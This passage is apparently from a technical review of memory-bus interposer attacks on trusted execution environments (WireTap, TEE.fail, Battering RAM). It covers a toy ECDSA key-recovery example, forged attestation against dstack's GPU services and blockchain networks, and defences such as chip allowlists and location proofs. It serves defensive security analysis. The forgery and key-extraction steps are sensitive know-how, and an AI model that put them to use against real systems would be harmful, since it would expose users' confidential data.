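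AMD's fix for BadRAM doesn't help here. The firmware version is recent enough, and the ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE bit is correctly set to one because the machine searched for aliases before any existed. A verifier that follows AMD's BadRAM bulletin exactly will accept the forged report. The attack affects EPYC processors with DDR4 memory, including the Milan chip that runs the sub-agent in the agent example. Later EPYC generations use DDR5.

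### How repeated ciphertext reveals a signing key

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the interposer only records what crosses the bus. They depend on deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An invented example with very small numbers may help show how an attacker could use this to recover a private key.

Intel's attestation key and PCK both use ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Let $d$ be the private key and $z$ the hash of the message. For each signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number $k$ and multiplies a fixed, public point $P$ on the curve by it. The result gives a number $r$. The signer then computes

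$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is a public constant. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$, and anyone who has the message can compute $z$. Only $k$ and $d$ are secret. Anyone who learns $k$ can therefore rearrange the equation and get the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

The attacker's task is thus to find $k$, which the signer uses once and then discards.

Multiplying a point by a large number one bit at a time is slow, so cryptographic libraries take several bits of $k$ at once. They first compute a small table of multiples of $P$, then fetch one entry for each group of bits. Suppose $n$ is 101 and the program takes two bits at a time. Its table needs four entries: zero, one, two and three times $P$.

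Suppose also that the program prepares each entry in the same working buffer before storing it in the table. The program's code is public, so an observer on the memory bus knows the order in which the entries appear. He records the ciphertext of the buffer each time:

| Value in the buffer | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| 0 × P | 9c41 |
| 1 × P | 27e8 |
| 2 × P | b05d |
| 3 × P | 6af2 |

His dictionary shows only which ciphertext corresponds to which value at this one address. He hasn't broken the encryption and doesn't know the memory key.

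The program now signs a message. For each group of bits in $k$, it copies the matching table entry into the same buffer. The observer sees 6af2, then 27e8, then b05d. He looks these up and gets entries 3, 1 and 2, or 11, 01 and 10 in binary. Together they make 110110, so $k$ is 54.

Suppose that the message hash is 33 and the signature is $r = 20$, $s = 31$. The observer puts these numbers into the equation:

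$$31 \times 54 \equiv 33 + 20d \pmod{101}$$

The left side leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 101, so $20d$ must leave a remainder of 25. The only possible private key is $d = 77$, since $20 \times 77 = 1540$, which is 25 more than a multiple of 101.

Real keys of this type have 256 bits, but the dictionary doesn't have to be much bigger. If the program takes four bits at a time, the observer needs 16 dictionary entries and 64 matches. He needs only one signature, because $d$ is the only unknown left once he has $k$. Chuang and colleagues outline their attack in the same two stages. They build a dictionary from the ciphertexts of the lookup table, then watch which entry the program uses for each group of bits.

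Good cryptographic libraries already guard against spying by using constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. In the example, a constant-time program might read all four table entries every time and use arithmetic to keep the one it needs. Timing the program, or recording only the addresses as Lee and colleagues did, then reveals nothing about the secret.

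But the buffer still has to end up holding the right table entry, which depends on $k$. Constant-time code hides when and where the program accesses memory, but not whether the value there is the same as before. A program could hide this too by mixing fresh random data into a secret value before each write, though its author would have to do so for every value that depends on a secret. The original SGX did the equivalent automatically for all programs, through the counter that changed at every write.

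### From the attestation key to the PCK

WireTap came first and targeted SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers slowed the memory traffic, gained control over the enclave's execution by flushing the cache, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Flushing matters because a processor keeps recently used data in its cache, and data in the cache do not cross the memory bus.

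TEE.fail, published on 28 October, extended the method to DDR5. This mattered for TDX because servers with TDX use DDR5 memory. Intel had described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4, but it now said the researchers had extended the work to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

Chuang and colleagues' equipment could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before a server will activate SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore worked out how a fifth-generation Xeon distributes physical addresses among its modules, then changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also controlled the enclave's execution closely enough to start each recording at the right moment.

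A TEE leaves the operating system all of these powers, and the attack combines them with a view of the bus.

The researchers used this setup against the PCE, the Intel enclave that holds the PCK, on a machine with the status UpToDate. They needed to observe only one signing operation to extract the key. The PCK is more valuable to an attacker than the SGX attestation key that WireTap took, because it can also certify keys for TDX. Once attackers have the PCK, they no longer need the interposer or the server.

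A TCB recovery would give the platform a new PCK, and the stolen one would eventually count as out of date. But the attacker still has the server, so he can install the update himself, wait for Intel to certify the new key and steal that one in the same way. Microcode updates worked against Foreshadow because they removed the leak. Here the leak is in the memory encryption itself, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in its current processors. The researchers expect bus interposition to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

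### What Intel and AMD machines lost

The three attacks had different results on the two vendors' machines, mainly because of where each vendor keeps its signing keys.

| Attack | Result against Intel | Result against AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Read and write access to SGX memory, which puts attestation keys within reach | A genuine signature on a replayed launch measurement |
| WireTap | An SGX attestation key | None; the attack concerns SGX only |
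| TEE.fail | The PCK, which is enough to forge both SGX and TDX evidence | Signing keys that belong to software inside a guest |

Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, where the researchers stole them. AMD's VCEK is in the Secure Processor, and none of the three attacks took an AMD attestation key.

In the agent example, the operator of the planner's Zen 5 server therefore couldn't use TEE.fail to forge a report for a fake planner. But he might steal the private key that the real planner uses for its encrypted connections, then impersonate the planner and present its valid report as proof.

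AMD's defence against dictionary attacks, Ciphertext Hiding, addresses a weakness in SEV-SNP that could be exploited without an interposer or any physical access. SGX and TDX prevent software from reading or writing a TEE's ciphertext, but SEV-SNP prevented only writing, as Wilke explains in a dissertation on the security of TEEs. A malicious hypervisor could therefore watch a guest's ciphertext change and draw conclusions about the data, and Wilke exploited this.

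On Zen 5 processors, Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. This blocks the software attack, which is more worrying for a cloud customer because an intruder could carry it out remotely. But the processor still encrypts memory the same way, so repeating ciphertext still crosses the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used that repetition to extract the OpenSSL signing keys mentioned earlier, even though OpenSSL's ECDSA code is constant-time. Older chips without Ciphertext Hiding are exposed to both the software attack and the physical one.

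Intel's cryptographic-integrity mode has nearly the opposite strengths. With this mode on, the processor stores a short authentication code with each block of memory and checks it when reading the block back. Intel recommends the mode as additional protection against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. In TDX the code has 28 bits, so a block that someone has altered at random would pass the check about once in 268 million attempts:

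$$2^{28} = 268{,}435{,}456$$

An attacker who restores old ciphertext through an alias also can't restore its original authentication code, because the processor performs the write and stores a code of its own with the data. A more elaborate interposer could record and replay the data and the code together. This would be much harder to build, but the mode has no counter that would detect the replay.

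The mode doesn't protect against a passive observer, because an authentication code only detects changes to a block, and WireTap and TEE.fail don't change anything. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors, the generation from which Chuang and colleagues took a PCK, and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It may protect these newer servers from a future version of Battering RAM, but it isn't available on the third-generation machines that the attack has already broken.

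### The dispute over physical attacks

Neither AMD nor Intel treated the attacks as flaws to repair. On 30 September, AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its bulletin AMD-SB-3024 on Battering RAM, that it planned no mitigation because the exploit was outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. It gave the same reason four weeks later in AMD-SB-3040, its bulletin on TEE.fail. Intel declined to issue either WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities that many organisations use to decide what to patch. According to The Hacker News, the chip designer Arm also considers physical attacks out of scope.

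The vendors can fairly say they gave warning. AMD points to a table in its 2020 SEV-SNP white paper, and Intel to its 2021 white paper on server SGX. Intel describes the protection that AES-XTS gives against a physical attacker as limited confidentiality, with no integrity or replay protection. Anyone who read these documents closely could have predicted attacks of this kind, though not what they would cost.

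The weaker encryption was adopted because the older scheme covered at most 512 MB, too little for a large language model or an ordinary database. Chuang and colleagues call the change a step back, but say that keeping the old guarantees at a larger scale needs more research.

The remaining encryption still offers some protection against someone with physical access. TU Graz's abstract mentions two physical threats that memory encryption is supposed to address, bus snooping and cold-boot attacks, in which a thief removes a memory module and reads what is left on it. The thief gets a single snapshot, with one ciphertext for each address, so he can't see values recur over time and can't easily build a dictionary. Deterministic encryption therefore works reasonably well against cold-boot attacks, though it works badly against someone who can keep observing the ciphertexts.

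The researchers mainly object that many customers buy TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. If the customer has to trust whoever runs the chip not to open the case, the first two roles are no longer fully separate.

Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Chuang and colleagues describe actual deployments that lack this protection. Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it presents a trusted attestation status, so the machine's administrator also has physical access to it. Some of these projects knew about earlier attacks on TEEs but argued that attackers would need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.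 That argument no longer holds, because the interposer attacks cost $50 or $1,000.

Shen and Qin also compare memory attacks with fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, to make it malfunction. They consider memory attacks generally less demanding and note that some need only software. They also observe that AMD has chosen to mitigate only some memory attacks. AMD fixed BadRAM with a firmware change, but no comparable change would stop Battering RAM. The threat model may explain the difference, since BadRAM doesn't always require opening the machine, but another possible reason is that only BadRAM had a practical fix.

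When they published, the researchers knew of no use of these attacks outside a laboratory. This is some evidence that real attacks are rare, which is plausible because an attacker needs a server of the right type, privileged control over it and considerable skill, and many thieves will find an easier way in. But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for most attacks, because a verifier would see no sign of a passive interposer or of a stolen PCK used carefully.

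How much the vendors' exclusion matters to a customer depends on who the operator is. In a large cloud company, the administrators who control hypervisors usually work remotely, and other people guard and maintain the servers. A TEE can still protect the customer's data from a dishonest administrator, or from an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, because neither can fit an interposer. It can't protect the data from the company as a whole, or from a government that can compel the company to cooperate. If the operator is an unknown person with a server at home, the vendors have excluded the main threat.

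Choosing a careful operator isn't enough, because an attacker can use a key stolen from another machine. If the agent's key-release service accepts any up-to-date Intel platform, a thief with a PCK from a second-hand server can pose as the model server and ask for the user's keys, however well guarded the real server is. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and suggests that platform owners identify which platform certificates are theirs. A verifier that followed this advice would check that the machine is genuine and that it is one the verifier recognises.

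## What stolen keys did to deployed systems

The WireTap and TEE.fail teams used their stolen keys to attack separate copies of services that people already relied on. They used copies for ethical reasons, Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Most of the demonstrations needed only one compromised Intel server.

### A GPU report with no host

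The published case closest to an AI agent's model server involves dstack, an open-source toolkit from the Phala Network. It lets developers run packaged applications in TDX confidential VMs with few changes to their code. With an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode, it can host a language model and supposedly prevent the operator from reading the prompts. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes several services built on such GPUs.

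A customer of such a service gets a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report for the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the two together should show that prompts, model weights and generated text are protected throughout, including on the encrypted link between processor and GPU.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, describes how a GPU produces its attestation report and how a verifier checks it. Each GPU has a secret identity key in its fuses and a matching certificate. The GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked, and then examines the report. If every check passes, the user can put the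 GPU into its ready state.

These checks establish that a genuine GPU with acceptable firmware produced the report, but not which virtual machine is using that GPU, since NVIDIA doesn't bind the report to a particular VM. This does no harm in an honest deployment, because the software inside the confidential VM checks the GPU itself, sets up the encrypted link and passes the report to the customer. The customer's only evidence that the processor and GPU are paired is the TDX quote, which shows that the right software is running.

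Chuang and colleagues had a stolen PCK, so they could forge that quote. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the service on an ordinary machine and signs a TDX quote containing the measurement that the customer expects.
2. When the customer asks for GPU evidence, the attacker gets a report from a genuine GPU in another computer and passes it on.
3. Both pieces of evidence pass, and the customer sends data to a machine whose operator can read all of it.

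The researchers pointed out that they didn't need to own a GPU. A nonce wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can forward it to a distant GPU and get back a fresh report.

Chuang and colleagues ran two dstack applications this way, a host for Jupyter notebooks (documents in which people run code on their data) and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protection, and CyberInsider reports that the researchers obtained users' data in plain text. The researchers conclude that they can break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

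No NVIDIA component failed in this attack. The attack did not expose the GPU's key, and the GPU's report was accurate. Revoking its certificate would disable an uncompromised GPU, and the attacker could use a report from another one. Binding the report to a host would be a better fix, but probably an incomplete one. GPU attestation lets the virtual machine check the GPU but may not provide the reverse check, so an attacker with a forged quote might attach his own GPU to the unprotected machine.

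According to Goodin, NVIDIA had advertised protection against anyone with physical access to the servers. It responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical controls, together with controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk. But the researchers forged TDX evidence, so the reduction in risk has to come mostly from the physical controls. Those controls protect the machines inside a data centre, but an attacker can use a machine somewhere else.

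On the day of the disclosure, Phala (2025) told its cloud customers that they needed to do nothing, because its servers were in guarded data centres and customers could check them against a list of approved processors. It made larger changes after an outside researcher, Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs, examined dstack's verification software in January 2026. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) lists what he found:

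- The library that checks Intel quotes didn't insist that they came from an authorised Quoting Enclave.
- The verifier reported an outdated or revoked TCB status but didn't reject the evidence because of it.
- Phala's public Trust Center displayed GPU evidence without checking NVIDIA's certificates.
- The platform didn't enforce the link between processor and GPU.

Phala fixed the first two and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The Quoting Enclave check doesn't stop a thief who has a PCK, because the thief can also use that key to certify a false statement about the Quoting Enclave. For the GPU, Phala added a nonce and had the Trust Center verify the evidence through NVIDIA's attestation service. These changes stop invented reports and old ones, but not a live relay. Phala planned to add a startup check of the GPU's mode in a later release. That check would run inside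 the confidential VM, so it wouldn't help a customer who only believes they have one.

In the agent example, checking the GPU's evidence as well as the TDX quote wouldn't stop the key-release service from giving the user's keys to a fake model server. The planner could also send that server her email and source code.

The impostor still has to get the planner to connect to it. Secret Network's developers, who also sell confidential AI services, made this point in their own defence. They run all the servers for those services in certified clouds, so an outsider would have to redirect customers' traffic to a fraudulent server. This is an obstacle for outsiders, but not for the company running the service, which decides where the traffic goes.

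### Two checks with one root

BuilderNet, developed by the research company Flashbots, assembles transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone who can see a large pending purchase can profit by buying first, a practice called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX confidential VMs so that the operators can't see pending orders. According to Goodin, the network builds blocks worth millions of dollars each month.

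A confidential VM on Microsoft's Azure cloud can supply evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in addition to its TDX quote. A TPM records which software a computer started. It is usually a separate chip, but Azure's is virtual. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Microsoft's software manages the TPM inside the confidential VM. The TDX measurement covers that software, while the customer's software is covered by the TPM's records.

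A verifier can establish that the TPM's signing key is genuine by following a certificate chain to a Microsoft root or by relying on the TDX quote, which can include a hash of data that identifies the key. Flashbots acknowledges that TEE.fail also describes forging Azure's TPM evidence. The researchers had an Intel key but no Microsoft key, so a forgery could succeed only against a verifier that relied on the TDX quote. Against such a verifier, an attacker creates his own TPM key, puts the matching hash in the forged quote and signs whatever startup record he likes. The TPM therefore adds no protection against someone who can forge the quote. If the verifier also required Microsoft's certificate, the attacker would need to defeat Microsoft's key as well.

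The researchers showed that a malicious operator with a stolen attestation key could join BuilderNet and obtain its configuration secrets. With those secrets, the operator could decrypt confidential orders and use the Ethereum wallet that pays validators (the participants who approve blocks). The operator could also frontrun other people's transactions while presenting attestation evidence that looked normal.

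Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory, and it changed nothing. In the real network, Flashbots admits only approved operators, requires them to use vetted clouds and checks each node's network address against a list. Unlike the TPM evidence, the address list is independent of Intel, and it should keep out a stranger who has a stolen key.

An approved operator might still get past this defence by renting an ordinary virtual machine at an approved address, running the software there without TDX and presenting evidence signed with a key from another server. The operator would need physical access only to their own Intel server. Flashbots argues that the attacks are infeasible because nobody can get physical access to machines in the approved clouds, but that argument doesn't cover this case.

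### One master key for every node

In 2022, the SGX.Fail team showed that one vulnerable node could reveal the master key for all of Secret Network. According to the team's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Secret Network stopped registering new nodes on 5 October that year, and nobody could be certain that an attacker hadn't already taken the key. In 2025 every validator still shared a single master key, and the two interposer teams obtained it in different ways.

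In WireTap, researchers used a stolen attestation key to forge the evidence for a new node on Secret's test network, passing off their own program as a genuine Secret enclave. The network accepted the node and sent it the master key.

TEE.fail stole a workload secret instead. It used a genuine node's private key to get the master key, while that node's attestation stayed valid. Chuang and colleagues had a PCK, so they could also have forged a new node, but they chose to show that an attacker didn't need a PCK.

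The difference determines which defences work:

| | WireTap's route | TEE.fail's route |
|---|---|---|
| Key stolen first | An Intel attestation key | A Secret node's own private key |
| Evidence the network sees | Forged | Genuine |
| Effect of refusing new nodes | Blocks the attack | None, if the attacker runs an existing node |
| Effect of revoking the server's Intel certificate | Blocks the forged newcomer | Can exclude the node, but doesn't recover the master key |

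Secret Network had prepared for WireTap before the public disclosure. Version 1.22 suspended the admission of new nodes, restricted the network to a list of known ones and replaced the master key in case somebody else had found the same technique. The project said the attack endangered only privacy, not funds, and that it had no evidence of a real theft.

After TEE.fail, the project described the new attack as essentially an extension of WireTap to more processors and relied on the same measures. That description fits the hardware attack, but not what the researchers did to Secret. A list of approved nodes keeps out new nodes with forged attestations, but a single approved operator could still extract the master key by physically attacking their own server. Goodin's claim that the list eliminates the possibility of extracting the key therefore seems too strong.

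When Goodin asked Meta about WhatsApp, which uses SEV-SNP for some AI features, the company said additional protections would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers. It didn't dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from its real servers.

A network can also limit what one stolen key reveals. Oasis, another blockchain network with private contracts, said that neither WireTap nor Battering RAM had affected it. Its reasons, as summarised by the blockchain security company Hacken, are that critical components run on the original SGX, whose memory encryption doesn't repeat ciphertext, and that the network replaces its transaction keys regularly, so a stolen one should expose only a limited period. Oasis also has a blacklist of processors and controls who can join the groups of nodes that manage keys. These are the project's own claims, and it did tighten its admission rules after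 the researchers contacted it privately.

### Any genuine chip would do

In the forged-evidence attacks, the targeted systems accepted evidence from any Intel platform of a suitable type with a good enough status, so the researchers could choose whichever machine was easiest to open.

WireTap demonstrated the same weakness on Phala's older SGX network and on Crust, a decentralised storage network. Phala said that its master key remained safe because only a restricted group of nodes held it, and that no node had joined the group since the network began, but it still shut down its SGX machines. It also announced a move to TDX, which it described as hardened against physical attacks on the memory bus. Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX with an attack of that kind.

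Crust, a storage network, relies on attestation to show that its nodes behave honestly. A stolen key let an operator handle data outside a TEE while presenting evidence that the data was inside one. Goodin reports that Crust added mitigations but doesn't describe them.

Projects that rely on a permissive verifier can inherit its weakness. Automata's software lets blockchain programs check Intel quotes, and it is deployed on 11 blockchains, according to the review by Ritual's engineer. The TEE.fail team got Automata's test version to accept a forged quote with nonsensical measurements. The quote passed at the UpToDate level because its signatures were valid. The researchers named ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi as projects that rely on Automata and would lose their guarantees in the same way.

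Several of Automata's users add other checks, such as a list of accepted measurements. That list would reject the nonsensical quote, but a forger can copy an accepted measurement into a new quote. A list of network addresses or a financial penalty for misbehaviour is more likely to limit the damage, because neither depends on the Intel key. The same review found that every network that published a response either already restricted its operators by means other than attestation or began to do so afterwards.

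TEE.fail used a genuine attestation key in a public bot that produced fake quotes. Intel updated its certificate revocation lists so that these quotes would fail, and told verifiers to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. A verifier with an older list in its cache would still accept the quotes, as the sample verification tool distributed with the bot did. Intel's notice doesn't mention the key from WireTap.

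In this case Intel knew which key to revoke, because the researchers had announced the theft and were producing quotes with the key. For other thefts, Intel asks anyone who suspects that a genuine key is being used maliciously to report it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod points out that the theft may happen months or years before a machine enters service, for instance when the processor is second-hand. A data centre's guards can't prevent a theft from before the data centre bought the processor.

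## Proving where a machine is and who owns it

Since October 2025, the main response to memory interposers has been to require proof that a chip belongs to an operator the customer trusts to guard it. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions. A verifier can check that the hardware is in a secure cloud or, more restrictively, accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. They report that several blockchain projects are adopting both.

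Ordinary attestation evidence contains nothing about location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential VMs. Anyone can use them to start a VM on a TDX machine in a basement and get a quote that looks just like one from a Google data centre, because no Google signature connects the hardware to Google's buildings.

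### Why a stolen key fails a list of chips

A chip allowlist contains the identifiers of the processors whose evidence a verifier will accept. The idea is slightly older than the interposer attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (June 2025) discussed using Intel's processor identifiers for this purpose, or having a third party certify a machine's physical location.

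On SGX and TDX, the identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which Intel writes into the PCK certificate. Suppose the agent's key-release service accepts a model server only if it runs on chip A, in a guarded data centre. An attacker buys a second-hand server with chip B and extracts that chip's PCK.

1. The thief forges a quote with the measurement that the service expects. The stolen PCK can certify any attestation key, so all the signatures are valid.
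2. He has to attach Intel's certificate for the PCK, because the verifier needs it to connect his signatures to Intel's root. That certificate contains the PPID of chip B.
3. The verifier looks for B on its list, doesn't find it and rejects the quote.

An attacker who steals a chip's provisioning certification key (PCK) can forge everything below that key in the chain, but he can't change the chip's identifier, which is one level above the key and covered by Intel's signature. He could attach another chip's certificate, which isn't secret, but the public key in it wouldn't match his signatures.

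AMD's Secure Processor writes a field called CHIP_ID into each attestation report, but someone with a stolen VCEK could write any value there. A verifier should therefore also compare the field with the chip identifier in AMD's certificate for that key.

A list of attestation keys would work too, but Sakurai rejects it because the keys, unlike chip identifiers, change at every TCB update, so someone would have to reissue the list each time. A list of chip identifiers also stops the measurement forgery of Battering RAM when the forger's processor isn't on it, because the forger needs a genuine signature from a machine he controls.

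Somebody has to compile such a list and vouch for it, and the schemes now on offer differ mainly in who does this.

### Statements from the provider or owner

AMD's VLEK, the alternative signing key for cloud providers, worked as a proof of affiliation before the interposer attacks, because its certificate identifies the provider. To request a key for a particular machine, the provider gives AMD that machine's CHIP_ID and firmware version.

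The verifier still has to trust AMD, and must now also trust the provider's physical security. It doesn't need a separate list, but it can't identify a particular machine from a VLEK certificate, because the certificate contains no chip identifier. Evidence forged with a stolen VLEK could therefore appear to come from any machine in the provider's fleet. The VLEK is also available only on SEV-SNP, and Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation opens it to organisations other than cloud providers.

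Intel's counterpart is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX platform belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format, which uses the Platform Instance ID (PIID). The PIID is another identifier in the PCK certificate, and it changes if the operator factory-resets SGX.

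1. The owner reads the PIID from the PCK certificate, from a quote or from the manifest that the server produces for registration with Intel.
2. An issuer signs a statement containing the PIID, the owner's name (preferably an internet domain) and the dates between which the statement is valid.
3. The verifier checks the attestation evidence as usual, then checks the issuer's signature and compares the two PIIDs.
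4. If they match, the verifier passes the owner's name to the relying party, which decides whether to trust that owner.

Intel doesn't sign these statements, so the relying party has to obtain the issuer's root certificate some other way. The issuer may also be a different organisation from the owner, so a relying party that wants an owner to vouch for its own machines has to require this in its policy.

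The first release of Intel's tool for creating platform ownership endorsements (POEs) only extracted identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice by Benny_Intel on Intel's support forum. Bronk and colleagues describe a version that also builds and signs the endorsement, and a second tool that checks it. Providers still have to choose to issue POEs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed the large clouds and found that Google had no signed statement of custody for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, although its use of Intel's standard attestation would make POEs easy to add. Azure's certificate for its virtual TPM already serves as such a statement.

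TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, works much like POE but covers several vendors. An organisation sets up its own certificate authority, validates each machine's evidence and issues a certificate for that machine's chip identifier. A verifier performs ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. Any organisation, including a bank or a blockchain community, can do this without permission from Intel or AMD.

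The prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a confidential-VM design. Sakurai could test CCA only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. The organisation can also publish its own revocation list, and checking it added less than a millisecond. If somebody reports that a machine has been compromised, the organisation can withdraw the machine's certificate at once instead of waiting for the chip vendor.

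### Binding the TEE to a provider's TPM

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), introduced in the paper *Proof of Cloud*, relies on the TPM, the component that records which software a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's identity key, so a TPM signature that traces back to the provider's root shows that the provider supplied the TPM. Showing that the TPM and the TEE are in the same machine is harder.

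On an ordinary rented confidential VM, the provider's software runs a virtual TPM. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote. Both contain measurements of how the virtual machine started, and the verifier checks that they agree. Agreement is weak evidence that both quotes came from the same machine, since two servers running the same software produce the same measurements. The customer relies on the provider to operate the virtual TPM honestly.

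DCEA gives stronger evidence on a bare-metal server, which the customer rents whole. There the design treats all the host software as potentially hostile:

1. At startup, an Intel processor feature measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program and records the results in the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved state.
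3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of that key. The provider's certificate covers the physical TPM.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonce, the hash and the measurements.

A hostile host could run the confidential VM in an uncontrolled location and forward TPM requests to an honest cloud server. The TDX quote contains the hash of the local virtual TPM's key, so a TPM quote from the cloud server doesn't match that hash. If the host modifies the virtual TPM, the signing key stops working.

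*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that DCEA prevents such substitutions by an attacker who controls the host software. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, but a thief with a PCK can. Such a thief might rent a genuine server from the provider, start the expected software and obtain a real TPM quote. He could then use his own machine to forge a TDX quote with the matching hash and measurements. Azure's TPM evidence had the same weakness when a verifier relied on the TDX quote to authenticate it.

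The forged quote would still contain the identifier of the chip whose key the attacker stole. A verifier could catch him if the provider had also stated which processor belongs with which TPM. DCEA therefore needs something like a chip list to resist key theft. DCEA adds to such a list evidence about the hypervisor, which neither POE nor TEE Anchor examines.

In tests on Google's cloud, a quote took about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. The paper estimates about 0.6 seconds for the whole procedure, a trivial delay for an agent that works for days. Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own vulnerabilities, and he cites TPM-Fail, an attack that doesn't require physical access. Availability is a bigger obstacle. The prototype works only with TDX, because SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements that DCEA compares. Of the five clouds in the paper's survey, only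 Google fully supported both the virtual-machine and bare-metal versions.

### A registry shared by several organisations

Customers may not have to wait for a provider to vouch for its machines, because the Proof of Cloud Alliance (separate from the paper of the same name) maintains a public registry that links chip identifiers to the facilities where the machines are. zkVerify (2025), which joined the alliance in December 2025, describes the registry as append-only and says several members check and sign each entry.

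According to Sakurai, members may witness a machine in person at its facility, attach tamper-evident radio tags or accept DCEA evidence. Adding a machine requires a majority vote. A verifier downloads the list of accepted chips and a revocation list from the alliance's database. The verifier therefore has to trust most of the members, but it doesn't have to rely on one provider's claim.

zkVerify argues that an attacker would have to defeat both the hardware and the physical location. Against an interposer, these are not independent barriers, because somebody who gets inside the facility can then break the hardware cheaply.

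| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier compares | TEEs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD and an enrolled cloud provider | Provider identity in AMD's certificate | SEV-SNP |
| POE | An issuer that the relying party trusts | PIID | SGX, TDX |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | Chip identifier | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA |
| DCEA | The cloud provider | Startup measurements and the hash of a TPM key | TDX |
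| Proof of Cloud registry | Several alliance members | Chip identifier | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

In the agent example, TEE Anchor or the registry could cover the processors of all four components. POE would not cover the planner and the sub-agent, which run on AMD hardware, and the VLEK would not cover the model server and the key-release service. None of these schemes covers the GPU, but a processor list would still have stopped the GPU relay against dstack, because that attack needed a forged TDX quote, which came with the wrong chip's certificate.

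### When the listed machine is the problem

A list offers little protection if the attacker can open one of the machines on it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. A dishonest technician could extract the PCK from a listed server, remove the interposer and keep the key. The key's certificate contains an accepted identifier, so quotes he forges anywhere will pass until somebody revokes the certificate. A chip match shows which processor a key came from, but this is good evidence of location only if the key has never left that processor.

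According to the same review, this attack would be hard to conceal in a large data centre. Somebody would have to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and several people may notice. The author worries more about compelled access. The United States government can use national security letters to demand records from a provider and forbid it to tell the customer. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, though that counts letters to all kinds of recipients and doesn't show that any concerned a TEE. A provider under such an order could intercept data as it enters or leaves the TEE, without touching the memory modules, and its machines would still pass every location check.

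Keys may also be stolen before the operator receives the machine. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that hardware arrives uncompromised, and TEE Anchor's threat model excludes supply-chain tampering. POE offers a partial remedy for second-hand servers. If the new owner does an SGX factory reset before requesting an endorsement, the platform gets a new PIID. The new endorsement doesn't cover a key stolen earlier, because that key's certificate has the old PIID. Sakurai also suggests a factory reset at deployment but leaves resettable identifiers for future work, so a list based on PPIDs may not separate old keys from new ones as cleanly. A factory reset doesn't remove a malicious component from the board.

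*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a dishonest operator who takes an endorsed server out of its data centre. The server keeps its PIID and still passes verification from its new location until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. That could take years, because Intel's tool issues endorsements for five years by default.

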